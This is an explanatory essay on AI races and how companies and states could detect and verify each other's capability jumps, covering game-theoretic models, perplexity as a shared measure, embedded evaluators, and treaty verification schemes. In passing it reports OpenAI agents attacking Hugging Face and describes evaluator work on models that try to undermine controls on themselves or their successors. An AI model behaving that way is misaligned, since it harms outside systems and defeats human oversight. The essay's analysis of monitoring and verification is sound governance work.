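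Chinese developers are currently about seven months behind American ones. That gap might discourage a Chinese developer from taking risks, or it might encourage a gamble, depending on how bad the developer thinks losing would be and whether its best model could win. Stafford and colleagues assumed that both states always know the size of the gap, so their results show how states might react to that knowledge but not whether secrecy would be safer.

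Knowing the gap can also help rivals bargain. *The IAEA Solution*, named after the UN's nuclear agency, models a pact in which the laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. When the rewards for leading are high, the size of the gap determines whether such a pact can prevent a race. Rivals with very different estimates of the gap would therefore struggle to agree on whether a deal was worthwhile.

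### Seeing a rival slow down

In the models so far, chance determines how capable each side is or how fast it learns, so seeing a rival's capability doesn't show whether the rival has been holding back. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI. Each firm's capability is the sum of its past speeds, so a rival that can see it can tell whether the firm has slowed down.

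A safety threshold, which could stand for progress in AI safety research, rises at a steady rate. When the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low compared with the profits from faster growth, pacing cannot last. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing can both be stable. At high risk, pacing is stable, but a race in which both firms always go at full speed is not.

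Fudenberg and Koh then hid each firm's progress until the firm deployed its model, after a fixed lag. At intermediate risk, pacing could survive only if this lag was short enough, as with the detection lag in the repeated game. With the profit figures from one of their examples and a constant risk above the threshold, raising that risk from 0.6 to 0.9 makes the longest tolerable lag about seven times as long. Firms that fear disaster more can tolerate more secrecy because cheating is also more dangerous for the firm that cheats.

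But transparency did not guarantee pacing. In the version with a lag, both firms could still end up racing, no matter how short the lag was. The model also assumes that both firms know where the safety threshold is and that, once the lag is over, they see each other's capability exactly, with no false alarms.

Partial transparency can even do harm. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies firms that cannot restart once they stop, and that learn of a rival's decision to stop after a random delay. If the delay is typically very long, both firms may race forever. But if each firm is only moderately confident that the other would ever stop, a somewhat shorter delay can make things worse, because each prefers to wait until it sees the other stop, and neither stops first. With a still shorter delay, stopping immediately can be stable again.

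Other recent models add less on this question. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states choosing to race or pause, repeats the earlier warning against knowing too much about a rival's progress. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) assumes that both players learn about safety at the same fixed rate, which excludes the case where one player sees the other taking more care and responds.

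### How people race

Experiments with human players offer some evidence on that response. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, studied 172 pairs of participants. In each round, participants moved one step forward if they chose safe development. Unsafe development moved them one and a half steps and paid more. Races lasted at least five rounds, then ended at random. Each unsafe choice also raised the chance of a setback for a participant who won or tied, up to 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group.

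Participants were more likely to choose unsafe development after seeing their opponent do so. In the fullest statistical models, seeing an unsafe choice almost doubled the odds of making one in the baseline case. Participants who were behind also tended to take more risks than those who were ahead, but this result was weaker, and the estimated effect of being ahead was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest models.

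Fernández Domingos and Han had not planned to test either pattern, so both still need to be tested in a new experiment. They had predicted that participants would behave more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's attitudes to risk would predict their choices, but the data supported neither prediction. In the experiment, a setback harmed only the participant who had taken the risk, whereas an AI disaster could harm everyone. Because all participants could see their opponent's choices, the experiment cannot show whether hiding them would have made the race safer.

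Simulated players are a poor substitute for people. Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play the same game and versions of it with three to five players. Models that could recall the rules well sometimes lost track of the state of the race or miscalculated their expected payoffs. Their choices could also change when the game was presented in a different but equivalent way. Pham and colleagues therefore warn against calling the models' behaviour strategic or human-like without checking that the models understand the game.

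### Capability and care

None of these studies directly compares disclosing capability with disclosing precautions, but Armstrong and colleagues' model can show why the difference matters. Suppose teams A and B again have capabilities of 0.8 and 0.6, and enmity is 0.5. If the teams know only each other's capabilities, A chooses a safety of 0.4, the risk of disaster is 60%, and the average payoffs are 0.4 for A and 0.2 for B. If both took every precaution, A would still win, there would be no disaster, and the payoffs would rise to 1 and 0.5.

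But B could then cheat. With A at full safety, B could win by lowering its own safety to just below 0.8, which would raise its payoff from 0.5 to almost 0.8. If A could see this before the race ended, it could lower its own safety slightly and stay ahead, so B would gain nothing by cheating. In this example, the leader has to cut its precautions when the teams know each other's capabilities, but both teams can keep theirs if they can also see each other's precautions. At maximum enmity, though, B gets nothing either way, so A would have to offer B something to make an agreement worth its while.

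Openness about precautions can do harm when the precautions are poor. If the pattern in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment holds for companies, a developer that sees a rival skimping on safety is more likely to do the same. Disclosure would then help most when it came with a way to correct the poor precautions.

Sharing safety techniques is also different from showing that one is careful. In an example where two states had little enmity toward each other, Stafford and colleagues found that both always deployed the most powerful version they could build if its risk of disaster was below about 17%. Above about 20%, neither did so until it had fully mastered the technology. A shared technique that reduced the risk from 21% to 16% could therefore make a disaster more likely overall, though a larger reduction might still make the race safer.

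If developers agree to limit their pace, they have to reveal something about their capabilities so that rivals can check that they have complied. But rivals may need to know only whether a developer is within the limit, not exactly how far ahead it is.

In practice, information about a company's precautions is hard to separate from information about its capabilities. When Anthropic explained in April 2026 why it was withholding Mythos, it showed rivals that it was being careful and that it had a model powerful enough to withhold. But an embedded evaluator could confirm a company's precautions without publishing the test results that reveal the size of its lead.

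## How companies can detect a rival's jump

Frontier developers rarely tell competitors how capable their unreleased models are, so rivals have to work it out from test scores, safety documents, job adverts and building sites. Most of this evidence is late or vague.

### Signals that outsiders can see

Public benchmarks allow the most direct comparison, since anyone with access to two companies' models can give them the same test. But scores usually appear only when a company releases a model. An ordinary release can also look like a jump if the developer has tuned the model for popular tests. Once the best models answer almost every question correctly, rivals are likely to miss a real jump because it barely raises the score. According to *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an OpenAI essay by chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, GPT-4 largely exhausted the benchmarks researchers had used for GPT-2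 and GPT-3.

A combined index such as Epoch AI's reduces the influence of any one bad benchmark. But it still depends on scores from models that outsiders can test, so companies can't use it to detect a jump any sooner than they could with individual benchmarks.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, measures their time horizon. A model's time horizon is the time a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. This measure is easier to interpret than a benchmark score, but by 2026 the best models had reached the ceiling of METR's tests. The tests can't show whether a model at the ceiling is slightly or far better than its predecessor, so they are least useful when a jump is large.

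A system card describes a model's capabilities and the risks its developer tested for. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* points out that California and New York have laws requiring developers to publish system cards. A rival can learn more from a system card than from a score, such as how well the model carried out cyberattacks in tests. But developers normally publish the card with the model, and they have a lot of freedom over what to include. Anthropic also wants the law to require developers to report regularly on their overall risks, and these reports would not have to wait for a release.

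Data centres give much earlier warning, because rivals can see construction work and large power contracts long before a developer trains anything on the new machines. From these signs, rivals can estimate how much computing power the developer will have, but not whether it will train a new model or serve existing customers. The signs also don't show improvements in how efficiently a developer uses its computers. A METR employee known online as Tenobrus, writing in a personal capacity, described such improvements as a very large component of the recent acceleration in AI research. If so, a company could make a jump without any new construction that rivals could see.

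Hiring is a weaker clue. A burst of job adverts for chip designers or reinforcement learning specialists may reveal a company's plans months ahead, but it doesn't show whether the plans worked. Hiring will also become less informative if AI systems take over more of the research, since a company could then speed up without adding staff.

### Models that stay inside the company

Most of these signals are missing when a developer uses a model only internally. The model has no public score and may not have a system card yet. The data centre that trained it looks the same from outside however capable the model is.

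Claude Mythos was such a model until April 2026, when Anthropic explained why it was withholding the model. A rival that relied on this explanation had a detection lag of about two months, while one that waited for the June release had a lag of four months. Amodei acknowledged a four-month delay in October. In the repeated game above, the extra two months lower the highest tolerable monthly chance of a decisive win from 29% to 16%.

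Anthropic's explanation halved the lag, and Anthropic had its own reasons for giving it. A developer quietly using a model to build a better one would have had less reason to say anything.

Outside testers have had a similar problem, because until recently they often received only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that some of the worst risks may arise while a company uses a model internally, often long before release. Its example is the OpenAI agents that attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. The behaviour arose long before a test of the final version could have caught it. Apollo sells its services as an evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but the point about timing holds regardless.

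### Perplexity as a shared measure

On 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposed that companies compare their models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Developers already use perplexity to track pretraining. OpenAI's leaders adopted the idea on 30 November in a wider proposal for limits on AI capabilities.

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. If p₁, p₂ and so on are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually came next, its perplexity on a text of N tokens is

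perplexity = exp[−(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N)/N].

Suppose the text is "The cat sat", with one token per word, and the model gave the three correct tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. Their product is 1/64. The perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4, so the model's uncertainty was on average equivalent to a choice among four equally likely tokens. A better model that gave each correct token a probability of 1/2 would have a perplexity of 2. Log-perplexity is the natural logarithm of perplexity, about 1.39 for the first model and 0.69 for the second.

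OpenAI published the log-perplexity of its models from GPT-3.5 onwards. It tested the models on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training data, as Hindustan Times reports in *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The table gives the values that Pachocki discusses and the perplexities they imply if OpenAI used natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
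|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A more recent model | 0.76 | 2.14 | Groundbreaking results in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | Further major capabilities, as yet unknown |

Perplexity has a large advantage as a signal of a jump because a developer can measure it right after pretraining, before the later training, safety tests and release that delay benchmark scores. OpenAI's graph included an unreleased model. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted a large improvement from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 and a further gap between GPT-6.2 and OpenAI's next internal model. Rivals could not have learned of that gap from public benchmarks.

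Pachocki admits that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stands. He also tells them that the recent improvement came mostly from long-term research and investment in computing power, and to a lesser extent from automation. When Hindustan Times reported on the essay, no other company's figures were available for comparison.

Pachocki himself lists several weaknesses, starting with the difficulty of comparing companies. Developers train on different mixtures of data and test on different texts. OpenAI can test its models on its own code, but rivals can't test theirs on it because OpenAI keeps it secret. And if a rival had trained its models on less code, they would score worse on such a test even if they were just as good at everything else.

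Companies also split text into tokens differently. Suppose another model splits "The cat sat" into six shorter tokens but gives the whole phrase the same probability, 1/64. Its perplexity is 2 instead of 4, although it predicted the text no better. Companies could remove this effect by averaging over characters instead of tokens. They would still have to agree on a text that none of them had trained on.

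Pachocki also concedes that perplexity misses gains from reasoning. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's own graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, because most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from reasoning and other training after pretraining. A rival that watched only perplexity would have missed most of the advance that made reasoning models possible and useful.

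If companies set limits based on perplexity, they would also have a reason to work harder on the kinds of progress it misses. Pachocki proposes using perplexity with other measurements, which would help only if those measurements captured gains from reasoning.

Even a perfectly comparable figure would be hard to interpret. Perplexity does not correspond to any particular task, and Pachocki writes that nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which level. Some of any text is unpredictable, so perplexity has a floor, but nobody knows where it is. Pachocki expects smaller reductions to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach it. A company that learned it was 0.05 behind would not know whether catching up would take weeks or a year.

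Others in the industry have raised some of the same doubts. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* reports that Microsoft's AI chief said companies' scores are not directly comparable, and that Google DeepMind researchers said a low score does not prove a model is accurate. The philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of OpenAI's graph might be an artefact of the company's measurement method. Mowshowitz thinks this unlikely but says OpenAI acknowledges that its sample of held-out text is small.

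In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and Brockman call perplexity the company's "closest approximation of model IQ" and suggest using it to help set shared capability thresholds. Constantin's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026) points out that they don't say who would check whether companies comply. Companies would need an outside check because one that reported its own perplexity could choose a text on which its model scores well or leave out its best model.

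### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Embedded evaluators could do this kind of checking, because they can see a model before its release. In his September essay, Amodei wanted them to verify that a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of its models and training processes. He did not ask them to tell rivals about capability jumps.

Amodei took the idea from banking. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators station examiners inside it to spot dangerous behaviour before it harms the public. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* notes that Anthropic accepts the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change what it is doing, whereas an AI company's evaluators can only make findings and publish some of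 them.

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had begun giving the outside evaluator METR employee-like access. Six METR employees received Anthropic computers, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, the METR employees cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models.

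The METR team publishes its own assessments of Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It does not report to Anthropic's management or, as a bank examiner would, to a regulator. Anthropic cannot veto the assessments, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories agreed beforehand. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it does not reveal what was removed.

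Anthropic has set up three tiers of access for outside evaluators. METR is the only organisation in the highest tier, and the others have fewer rights. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier and needs Anthropic's approval to publish. It is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August risk report on chemical and biological weapons.

OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names Apollo Research, METR, Goodfire and Transluce as assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes what each will study. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in the company's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish findings.

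Apollo Research will place six people at OpenAI for four months to investigate whether models try to undermine the controls on themselves or their successors. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo stresses its right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work.

OpenAI's assessors can see unreleased models, source code and training data, but only as far as each study requires. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot and the choice of assessors but argues that it falls short of the employee-level access Altman had promised. This matters for detecting a jump because an assessor with employee-level access might hear about a surprisingly strong model elsewhere in the company that an assessor with access to only one training run might miss.

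### What a rival learns from them

So far, rivals have learned little. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research, which is what competitors would most like to know. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to remove confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

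METR published this assessment on 5 November, within weeks of the period it covered. Embedded evaluators can therefore report in much less time than the four months Anthropic took to release a Mythos-class model. However, the redactions make such a fast report less useful to rivals, who learn METR's judgement but cannot check it or use the evidence to estimate Anthropic's lead.

There is a good argument for keeping that evidence private: if it included techniques that speed up research, publishing it could help competitors catch up and accelerate the race. But a rival deciding whether to hold back needs to know whether Anthropic has made a jump, even if it doesn't need the techniques, and redacting the techniques can easily remove that information too.

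Access did not remove the uncertainty either. METR reports that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its own researchers and Anthropic's were unsure what to conclude from it. Even without redactions, then, inspectors would not be able to give a rival an exact measure of another company's lead.

METR now works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so in principle it could tell each company whether the other was within an agreed limit, without revealing anything else. It could also run both companies' models on the same secret text and compare their perplexities. But current arrangements discourage this. Clubic reports that Anthropic keeps its model architecture from the METR team partly because evaluators may also work for other companies, and that even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the team's work. Anthropic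 also treats training information as commercially sensitive, so it might well redact a perplexity figure.

### Auditors under the White House Accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement, extends outside scrutiny to more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed it and promised to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. The broadcaster CNA reported that the companies met members of the Trump administration's AI task force on 3 December 2026 and set dates for some of the steps.

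| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for internal controls, including controls to stop models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

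These auditors have a narrower job than the METR team at Anthropic. Under the December milestones, they monitor model safety, and a board committee reviews whether the company has kept to the Accord. The milestones don't give auditors an employee's access or a right to publish, or require them to report a capability jump. A company could meet every deadline without its rivals learning anything more about its strongest internal model.

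The Accord's advantage is the number of companies it covers. If only Anthropic and OpenAI had outside evaluators, each would still have to worry about an unseen jump at Google, Meta or SpaceX. Having an auditor inside each company would at least give a later agreement something to build on. But a company could also treat the Accord's requirements as the most it has to do. OpenAI presents its four assessors as support for its commitments under the Accord, and Mowshowitz sees this as a sign that the company may be retreating from Altman's stronger promise.

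### When companies choose their own watchers

In all of these arrangements, the company chooses who examines it. It could pick someone lenient, or an evaluator could soften its criticism for fear of losing access. Anthropic tries to guard against this by requiring that evaluators own no shares in the company and do not depend on it financially or operationally. That rule doesn't cover dependence on access, and an evaluator whose reputation rests on its access to frontier developers could suffer if one of them shut it out.

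Before Anthropic's announcement, Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared leaks of trade secrets. A person familiar with the talks told Reuters that Anthropic had since become more open.

METR's conduct so far gives some reason to trust it. It disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the key evidence, even though this reflected poorly on Anthropic. It also published an investigation of the Hugging Face attack in August, and OpenAI still chose it as an assessor in November, so an evaluator can criticize a company and keep its access. But OpenAI was under heavy political pressure after that attack, and a company that attracted less attention might find it easier to drop a critic.

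Even an honest evaluator can review only part of what a company does. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objects that six people cannot audit a frontier AI company. He expects them to spend most of their time keeping up with internal documents, and points out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners. The comparison is fair, but a small team may be enough to notice a new model much stronger than the last, since many employees would be using it.

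For a rival, which evaluator a company chooses matters less than the company's control over what is tested and what is redacted. Even a fully independent evaluator will not reveal a jump if its contract covers only alignment tests, or if the company can remove the relevant figures. Under Anthropic's policy proposal, governments and industry would set standards for evaluators and make sure they have funding and access, which would make evaluators less dependent on the companies. Rivals would also need a rule that evaluators must promptly report when an internal model passes an agreed level of capability, and that the company cannot redact that fact.

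## How states could verify one another's AI progress

Neither the United States nor China is likely to trust evaluators picked by the other country's companies, so each would want its own evidence that the other was keeping an agreement. A government can hide a project more thoroughly than a company can, but it also has better means of finding a rival's hidden project, including satellites, spies and the power to negotiate inspections.

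*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into two tasks. A state has to check that its rival's declared AI work is what the rival claims, and that the rival has no undeclared work. The second check is needed because even a perfect account of one data centre is of little use if the rival has hidden another.

### Finding the chips

Training a frontier model takes thousands of specialised chips, and a building that holds them is hard to hide because of its size and power use. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that sites with the computing power of 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 AI chips are easy for intelligence services to find, and that sites with 10,000 probably are too. Scher and colleagues are unsure about 1,000 and think the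 search may become quite difficult below 100. These are educated guesses, and a state that expected a search could spread its chips over many small sites.

A state can also track AI chips from the factory. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of a type of machine needed to print them. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed that an international body monitor the factories, follow each chip to its buyer and keep a register of owners. If a chip disappeared on the way, its last holder would be held responsible. But companies bought hundreds of thousands of AI chips before any such register existed, and China is building its own supply chain.

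Even a complete register would not show what the chips are doing, so inspectors also need a way to check the training itself.

### Proving what a training run did

Shavit designed a scheme to show inspectors what a training run did without showing them the model. The scheme relies on the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. A large model has too many weights for one chip, so each chip holds a share of them.

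1. At random moments, built-in software briefly freezes a chip and copies its share of the weights to the owner's storage. It also records a hash of the copy, a short code that would almost certainly differ if anyone altered the copy. Because the timing is random, the owner can't swap in false weights just beforehand.
2. The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, with the data in order, the settings and full copies of the weights at regular intervals. At first, it gives inspectors only hashes of these files.
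3. Inspectors pick chips at random from the register, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the recorded hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce the transcript that explains it. The developer loads the files onto a small group of computers that both sides trust and that have no outside connection. These computers rerun a few short stretches of the training and compare the results with the saved weights. The match only has to be close, because small hardware differences make exact repetition unlikely.
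5. The same computers check whether the run followed the rules, for example by adding up the computing it used or by testing the finished model. The inspectors learn the answer but never see the data or the weights.

Inspectors don't need to examine every chip. Let q be the chance that a randomly chosen chip holds an incriminating snapshot. The chance that n chips all fail to reveal the run is (1 − q)^n, so catching it with probability p requires

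n ≥ ln(1 − p)/ln(1 − q).

Suppose a state owns 100,000 H100s and uses 4,030 of them for a year to exceed an agreed limit by 1.3 × 10²⁶ operations. If each chip takes a snapshot every ten days on average, it has a 95% chance of taking at least one in 30 days. A randomly chosen chip then has a 3.8% chance (95% of 4.03%) of holding evidence of the run, and inspectors need to check about 60 chips over the year for a 90% chance of catching it. Smaller breaches require far more checks. An overrun the size of GPT-3's training run would occupy only ten of the chips for a year, and inspectors would have to check about 24,300.

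For training runs of about 10²⁵ operations, Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could cover ten million chips worldwide. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, had 280 inspectors in 2021. Staffing is therefore a smaller obstacle than the technology.

The fourth step is the weakest part of the scheme, because a developer might invent a false transcript that leads to the same snapshot. Other researchers had already fooled the method that Shavit adapted, and he left a secure version as an open problem. One defence is to make the developer commit to its data and settings before training, when it can't know what the snapshots will contain. That is hard with reinforcement learning, because the model's own attempts produce much of the training data. The problem has grown since Shavit wrote, because reinforcement learning has become far more important.

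The chips are another difficulty. Many older ones lack the necessary security features, and the software can't reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling. A government might also suspect a chipmaker of building in a way for its rival to switch off the logging.

Later schemes depend less on the chip. Baker and colleagues describe one in which sensors measure a data centre's power use, and inspectors use the readings to estimate how much computing it did. The jobs the owner declares have to add up to that total, and trusted computers rerun parts of them, as in Shavit's scheme. If the declared jobs accounted for only 70% of the computing, the owner would have to explain the rest. In another scheme, a device that both sides have examined intercepts the data passing between chips and checks it against the declared job. Engineers could fit some versions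 of both schemes to chips already in use.

### Which methods are ready

These methods are three of the six layers of verification that Baker and colleagues identify, and the other three rely on people. Each layer could in principle verify compliance by itself if fully developed, so a state that used several would still have some protection if one failed.

| Layer | What it offers | Main obstacle |
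|---|---|---|
| Security features in chips | Records of what each chip did | Unsolved technical problems; some chips may need replacing |
| Network taps | Data passing between chips | The strongest versions need new hardware around the chips |
| Power meters and other sensors | A total to compare with declared jobs | Unsolved technical problems; the analysis needs trusted computers |
| Whistleblowers | Reports from people involved | Few people may know, and they may be loyal |
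| Staff interviews | Contradictions between accounts | Some people lie well |
| National intelligence | Spying, hacking and intercepted messages | Third parties find the evidence hard to check |

Governments could use the last three layers with relatively little preparation, but nobody knows how well they would work against a determined state. Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around the first three layers until researchers make substantial progress.

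Chip features able to withstand a capable state could take three to nine years to develop and put into use. Scher and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that development would take two to five years, with weaker versions available in months. In November 2025 they knew of no significant progress since then. Putting the features into use could take another four years if manufacturers had to make new chips, or one to two years if engineers could adapt old ones. In the meantime, inspectors would have to stay at the data centres or make sure the chips were off.

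### Jumps that leave little trace in hardware

Chip monitoring can miss a capability jump that comes from better algorithms. Scher and colleagues use a 2024 estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a project that needs 10,000 H100 chips today would need about 370 in three years, few enough that intelligence services might miss them. Progress can also come in one step. By the same estimate, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, reduced the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to almost two years of ordinary progress.

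A state could also make a jump by using models it already has to do AI research. With the methods of 2025, training a model requires chips to exchange data much faster than using one does, so inspectors could prevent training by connecting the chips with slow cables. But existing models could still do AI research on chips connected that way, and Scher and colleagues consider this kind of use much harder to monitor than training. They argued in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable of speeding up AI research substantially. If Amodei is right that recursive self-improvement has partly begun, this gap in verification is more serious now than when they wrote.

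People may be the best remaining source of evidence. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, and report a common belief that only hundreds of them are critical to frontier development. Foreign inspectors could interview many of these staff, track where they work and offer asylum to those who report a breach. A large secret project would have many potential witnesses, but a handful of researchers with ordinary computers could still go unnoticed. There will be fewer witnesses if AI systems do more of the research.

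### When monitoring helps an attacker

Better monitoring can make a state less willing to sign an agreement. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that monitoring has to reveal enough to catch cheating without revealing so much that it helps the other side win a war. Sometimes no amount of access satisfies both conditions.

In their model, state A monitors state B, which can secretly invest in weapons at a cost k. The investment succeeds with probability λ in each period. If it fails, A still detects the attempt with probability τ. S is the value of avoiding conflict or an arms race, which A can offer B as a reward for keeping the deal. G is what B would gain from the new weapons, compared with what it would get if the deal collapsed, and δ is again the weight on the next period. When A relies only on its own intelligence, a deal can hold if

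δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k.

The left-hand side is the reward B can expect to lose by cheating, and the right-hand side is what B can expect to gain by it. Suppose δ is very close to 1, λ is 0.1, S is 1, G is 5 and k is 0.1. B then keeps the deal only if τ is at least one third. If A's spies and satellites would detect an attempt only a fifth of the time, B has to give A more access. But if that access also showed A how to defeat B with few losses, A might do better to break the deal and attack.

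Coe and Vaynman find this problem in several historical cases. After the Gulf War, Iraq had no weapons programme to hide, but it obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use what inspectors learned to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. During the Cold War, most agreements between the superpowers covered only weapons that each side could monitor from outside. Inspections became possible in the rare cases where both sides expected to reveal little sensitive information.

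A state risks little by declaring where its data centres are, since rivals probably know the location of the largest ones already. Letting inspectors inside is much riskier, because they might copy a model's weights, learn research secrets or find out how the cooling and power systems could fail. Some data centres are also used for intelligence or military work, which a government would be especially reluctant to expose.

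Scher and colleagues want states to move their AI chips into a limited number of declared facilities, partly because this makes the chips easier to disable if a state breaks the agreement. A government that feared an attack would worry that this also makes the chips easier for an attacker to disable.

Coe and Vaynman's model also leaves out false alarms, which can end restraint even when nobody has cheated.

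### Checking without seeing

Limited-disclosure methods are meant to ease this problem by giving inspectors an answer without the data behind it. A team at the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes the ideal as a scheme that shows whether a party is following the rules without exposing either side's most important secrets. The team's main report, *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), examines several possible agreements. IAPS, a think tank whose staff contributed, says the report makes pessimistic assumptions about the technology and the politics. Harack argues in a later article (*AI Verification*, 2026) that new tools could make AI rules credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets.

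Shavit's trusted computers are one such tool. He also suggests that the owner could remove the storage from selected servers and send the chips to a neutral site, so that foreign inspectors would not have to enter the data centre. For sensitive facilities, Scher and colleagues suggest more automated checks and less physical access for foreigners.

These methods hide a model's weights and training data much better than they hide details of the data center. A state that sends chips to a neutral site doesn't have to show anyone its cooling system, but its rival still needs to know how many chips it has and where they are. Both governments also have to trust the computers used for verification, which would be an obvious target for spies because they would briefly hold some of a country's most valuable models. Limited disclosure makes inspections easier to accept but does not remove the conflict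 that Coe and Vaynman describe.

### A complete treaty draft

Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, have drafted a full treaty that combines most of these methods. They believe that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at all mental tasks, could cause human extinction. Their treaty goes well beyond pacing and would stop the advance of general AI capabilities, possibly for decades. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap for advanced artificial intelligence* (2023) had already proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development, but the MIRI draft sets out in much more detail how a halt might work.

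| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Training a new model with more than 10²⁴ operations | Banned |
| Further training of an older model with more than 10²³ operations | Banned |
| Training with 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | Needs prior approval and monitoring |
| Training with less than 10²² operations | Free of monitoring |
| Keeping more than 16 H100s, or chips of equal power, together | Only in a declared and monitored facility |

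The main limit is below the training compute of leading models in 2025. DeepSeek-V3, for instance, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train. Sixteen H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, would take about a week to reach 10²² operations and two years to reach 10²⁴. Someone with an unmonitored group of chips could therefore run small experiments but would struggle to exceed the main limit.

The draft treaty would give states 120 days to declare their larger groups of chips and move them into monitored facilities. Inspectors would monitor how owners used the chips, and any chips they couldn't check would have to stay off. An international technical body would track new chips from the factory and maintain a list of permitted training methods. The treaty would also ban research that would make general AI much more capable or cheaper to train, and research that would make the treaty harder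 to verify. These bans are meant to cover what chip monitoring misses, but they depend on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence.

The United States and China would at first be the only members of the council that runs the treaty. Inspectors from both countries would have to approve each medium-sized training run, so either government could stop the other's permitted work. Any country could ask for an inspection of a suspected secret site. If the council agreed, the host would have to grant access within 24 hours. But the council would decide by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Each of the two countries would also run its own intelligence effort, with access to everything the technical body collects.

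A country accused of a breach would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council found a breach, it could order closer monitoring, make the country give up hardware or call for sanctions. As a last resort, any member could sabotage, seize or bomb AI facilities if it had credible evidence of a forbidden project, and the others would promise not to retaliate. The council would review the action, but the draft does not require the member to get permission first. A country could leave after 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its larger groups of chips.

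The draft's biggest weakness is that its two most powerful members, the United States and China, could each block inspections of itself and findings against it. If one suspected the other of cheating and was blocked, it would have to let the matter go or act alone, perhaps by attacking a nuclear-armed country on evidence that might be wrong. The treaty would also have made that attack easier by gathering the target's chips at known sites. A government that took Coe and Vaynman's argument seriously would have good reason not to sign.

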